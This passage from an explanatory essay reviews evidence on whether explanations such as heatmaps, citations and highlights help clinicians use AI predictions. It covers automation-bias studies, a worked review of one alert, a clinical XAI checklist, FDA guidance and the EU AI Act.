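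Without a model, participants were right 73.0% of the time. They then saw three patients with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a model that the team had deliberately biased. The team randomly assigned some participants to also see explanations, which marked the regions of the X-ray that had influenced the model.

| What participants saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
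|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 |

Explanations recovered about two of the eleven points of accuracy that clinicians lost when they used the biased model. That difference was not statistically significant, and the data are consistent with anything from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The study therefore doesn't show that explanations are useless against bias, but they didn't reverse the whole loss, since the data put accuracy with explanations between 4.9 and 13.2 points lower than without a model.

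These explanations failed even though, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they showed that the biased models were using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The explanations marked areas of the X-ray in colour but didn't name the feature, so some participants may not have recognised what the marks meant. A faithful explanation is evidently not enough if the reader can't tell what it implies.

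Heatmaps added little to the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons in a study where they read 25 brain scans. The surgeons were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rates the study among the more reliable in its field.

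Some results are more favorable to explanations. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes one that varied whether the advice was correct. Participants who saw explanations were better overall at accepting good advice and rejecting bad than those who saw none. But the review also found cases of over-reliance, particularly when clinicians found an explanation very reassuring or were short of time.

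Such findings are hard to reconcile partly because few studies measure clinicians' performance, their decisions to follow or reject advice, and their attitudes together. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found only five that did. Wrong advice lowered performance in nine of the ten studies that examined it. Stan and colleagues want researchers to compare people with and without explanations while keeping the predictions the same, as Jabbour and colleagues did, and to record error detection, time and workload.

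Citations can have a similar effect to highlights. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions. The physicians then saw a language model's answer with the sources it cited, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. What happened when a physician and the model disagreed depended strongly on the sources:

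| | At least one source judged supportive | No source judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, model wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

So physicians who saw support in the sources were more willing to follow the model whether it was right or wrong, as in the invented alert example. Here the model was usually right, so more answers changed from wrong to right (110) than from right to wrong (23).

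The figures on wrong advice come from only 48 decisions. They also don't prove that the citations changed anyone's mind, because the physicians themselves judged how well the citations supported the answers. A physician already persuaded by an answer may judge its sources more generously. An experiment that assigned good and bad citations at random would show whether the citations themselves change physicians' minds.

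If explanations don't protect people from wrong predictions, a system could hide the predictions most likely to be wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians and patients much like those in the earlier study. On the conditions where the model was mostly wrong, the results were:

| | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatment withheld | Unneeded treatment given |
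|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Wrong predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Predictions hidden, with the message that the model "defers to you" | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the predictions stopped the overtreatment but not the undertreatment. Some participants may have taken a missing prediction to mean that the patient didn't have the condition, although they had ticked a box to confirm that it didn't mean this. The setup also favored the method, because the team used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, while a hospital would have to guess.

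There is less evidence about how explanations affect the time clinicians spend. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), clinicians who used a decision support tool took longer over each patient, partly because they were dealing with the problems it had flagged. All of the tool's users who answered a survey said it improved care, so the extra time may have been worthwhile. The study did not test explanations, but checking an explanation also takes time.

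### Reviewing one alert

In most of these experiments, participants could only look at an explanation, but a reviewer at a computer could do more with it. Suppose that on Tuesday night a clinical text model gives the woman with heart failure a 0.70 risk of needing intensive care within a day, and an attention map highlights "short of breath at rest".

The reviewer can start by finding the passage. A doctor wrote the sentence on Sunday, and colleagues copied it into the notes on Monday and Tuesday. The examination notes from Tuesday read "breathing comfortably". This check takes a minute and works even if the attention weights are unfaithful, because it tests the record rather than the model. But it doesn't justify dismissing the alert, since the model may have relied on something else.

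To find out, the reviewer needs software that can remove text and rerun the model. Deleting Tuesday's copy of the sentence lowers the predicted risk only to 0.68, because two copies remain. Deleting all three lowers it to 0.30. Most of the predicted risk therefore depended on a symptom that the latest examination didn't find. That is a reason to give the alert less weight, but not to skip seeing the patient. In the original example, the patient was struggling to breathe by Wednesday, so the alert would have been correct even though it relied mostly on outdated information.

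A counterfactual explanation might show that the model would not have raised the alert if the patient's breathing rate had been 18 instead of 28. The reviewer can then count the breaths again, in case someone mistyped the number. Treating the counterfactual as advice would be a bad mistake, because a sedative could lower the breathing rate to 18, and the model's predicted risk with it, while making the patient worse.

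Suppose a transition model flags a patient's new painkiller as the main trigger for her fluid retention. The medication chart shows that she took the first tablet at 9 p.m., but nurses had already recorded her weight gain at 6 p.m., so the painkiller can't have caused that gain. Missing her diuretic at 8 a.m. could have caused it, but the order of events doesn't prove that it did. The reviewer can also ask the patient whether she really missed that dose.

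Medical coders have a different job, and none of the user studies above tested them. A coder can usually check a suggested code by reading the highlighted passage, so the main risk is overlooking a diagnosis elsewhere in the record. Highlights draw attention to diagnoses the model has found, but in the coding study by Edin and colleagues, the model often highlighted nothing for the codes it missed. A useful trial with coders would measure wrong codes accepted, correct codes missed and minutes per record, with and without highlights.

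### What a checklist and two regulators ask for

*Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, by Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2025), lists 14 items for researchers who develop or test explanations for clinical software. The checklist is voluntary, and they call it provisional. Several items concern plausibility, such as how clinicians rate an explanation's relevance and coherence on a four-point scale. Others cover how much explanations change when developers retrain the model or switch methods.

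The checklist item closest to faithfulness is called correctness. It requires researchers to compare explanations with the ground truth, where one exists, and report the share that is correct. But the suggested measures for images compare the highlighted area with a region known to be relevant. If an expert chose that region, the measure tests plausibility rather than faithfulness. The checklist would be stronger if it separated the two.

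Brankovic and colleagues ask researchers to discuss whether their method can capture causal relationships and, if it can, to report how they validated this. They note that SHAP and LIME don't establish such relationships. The request is sensible because only researchers who make a causal claim have to provide causal evidence.

In the United States, software that supports medical decisions counts as a regulated medical device unless it meets four legal criteria, which FDA interprets in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The fourth is that a health professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation and so need not rely primarily on the software. In the current version of this nonbinding guidance, reissued on 29 January 2026, FDA recommends a plain-language account of the method, the data and the validation results, along with relevant information about the patient.

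One of the guidance's examples, software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, fails the fourth criterion partly because the doctor can't find out which key variables influenced the recommendation. The guidance includes no test of whether the variables listed influenced the output, and no request for causal evidence about the patient. A list of highlighted phrases might therefore seem to supply the missing information even if those phrases didn't influence the recommendation.

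Many of these models would have the same legal status even with a better explanation. The FDA treats software as a device if it detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and raises an alarm, partly because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of an urgent recommendation. It also warns that automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, gets worse under time pressure. The checks on the Tuesday night alert might take ten minutes, which is reasonable if the patient is breathing comfortably but far too long if they are not.

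The European Union's AI Act sets more general requirements for high-risk systems. Article 13 requires providers to make these systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly and override it. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions about them, but it covers a list of stand-alone uses, such as emergency triage, not medical devices in general.

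Most of this does not apply yet. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* explains that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 kept the core requirements but delayed those for high-risk systems. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the rules will apply to the listed stand-alone uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products, which include medical devices, from 2 August 2028. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* adds that the European Commission will be able to limit duties that duplicate existing device law.

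The Act doesn't explicitly require faithful explanations or causal evidence. One could argue that a misleading highlight breaches Article 13, because a user who is wrong about what led to the model's output can't interpret it properly. Technical standards could set a test for this, but by October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, and it covers quality management.

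### Explanation or validation?

Many clinicians and researchers believe that doctors need explanations before they can trust a model. *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* makes this case for life-or-death situations such as shock or multiple organ failure, and argues that opaque models have had limited uptake for this reason. This is a plausible account of why doctors hesitate to use models, but a weak argument for explanations, because making doctors less hesitant is good only if the model is trustworthy.

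Safety is a better argument for explanations. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model trained on MIMIC-III to predict death in hospital. Closer inspection showed that one of its strong predictors was a visit from a priest. The predictions could go wrong if visiting habits changed or if the model were used at a hospital with different ones.

Others argue that doctors should ask how well a tool works, as they would with a drug. *From Algorithm to Bedside* lists seven questions to ask before trusting a clinical AI tool, none of which is about explaining a single prediction. The questions include which decision the tool changes, whether researchers studied similar patients, how it performs on outcomes that matter, and what happens when it is wrong.

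The priest example shows a limit of this view. In a hospital where families call a priest to the dying, the visit does predict death, so a model that uses it would score better on other patients from the same hospital. A test elsewhere might reveal a drop in accuracy but not the reason. Inspecting the model can reveal the reason if the method is faithful enough. But developers can do this once, over thousands of records, before any doctor sees a prediction. This supports using explanations to audit models, but has little bearing on whether to show highlights on a ward's screens.

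The best argument for explaining single predictions is that validation gives only averages. A doctor who knows that 30% of alerts are correct still doesn't know whether a particular alert is. Jabbour and colleagues found that heatmaps hardly helped participants judge single predictions, but the participants couldn't delete a sentence and rerun the model, or compare a proposed trigger with a medication chart. Such checks might work better and are worth testing in a trial of the same size.

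A hospital needs to know how well its doctors do when they use a model, including any explanations on the screen, and validating the model alone can't establish that. Researchers often use simulations to estimate the benefit of hiding doubtful predictions, assuming that clinicians will then decide as they would have without a model. In the 2025 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians left more patients untreated than that assumption predicts.
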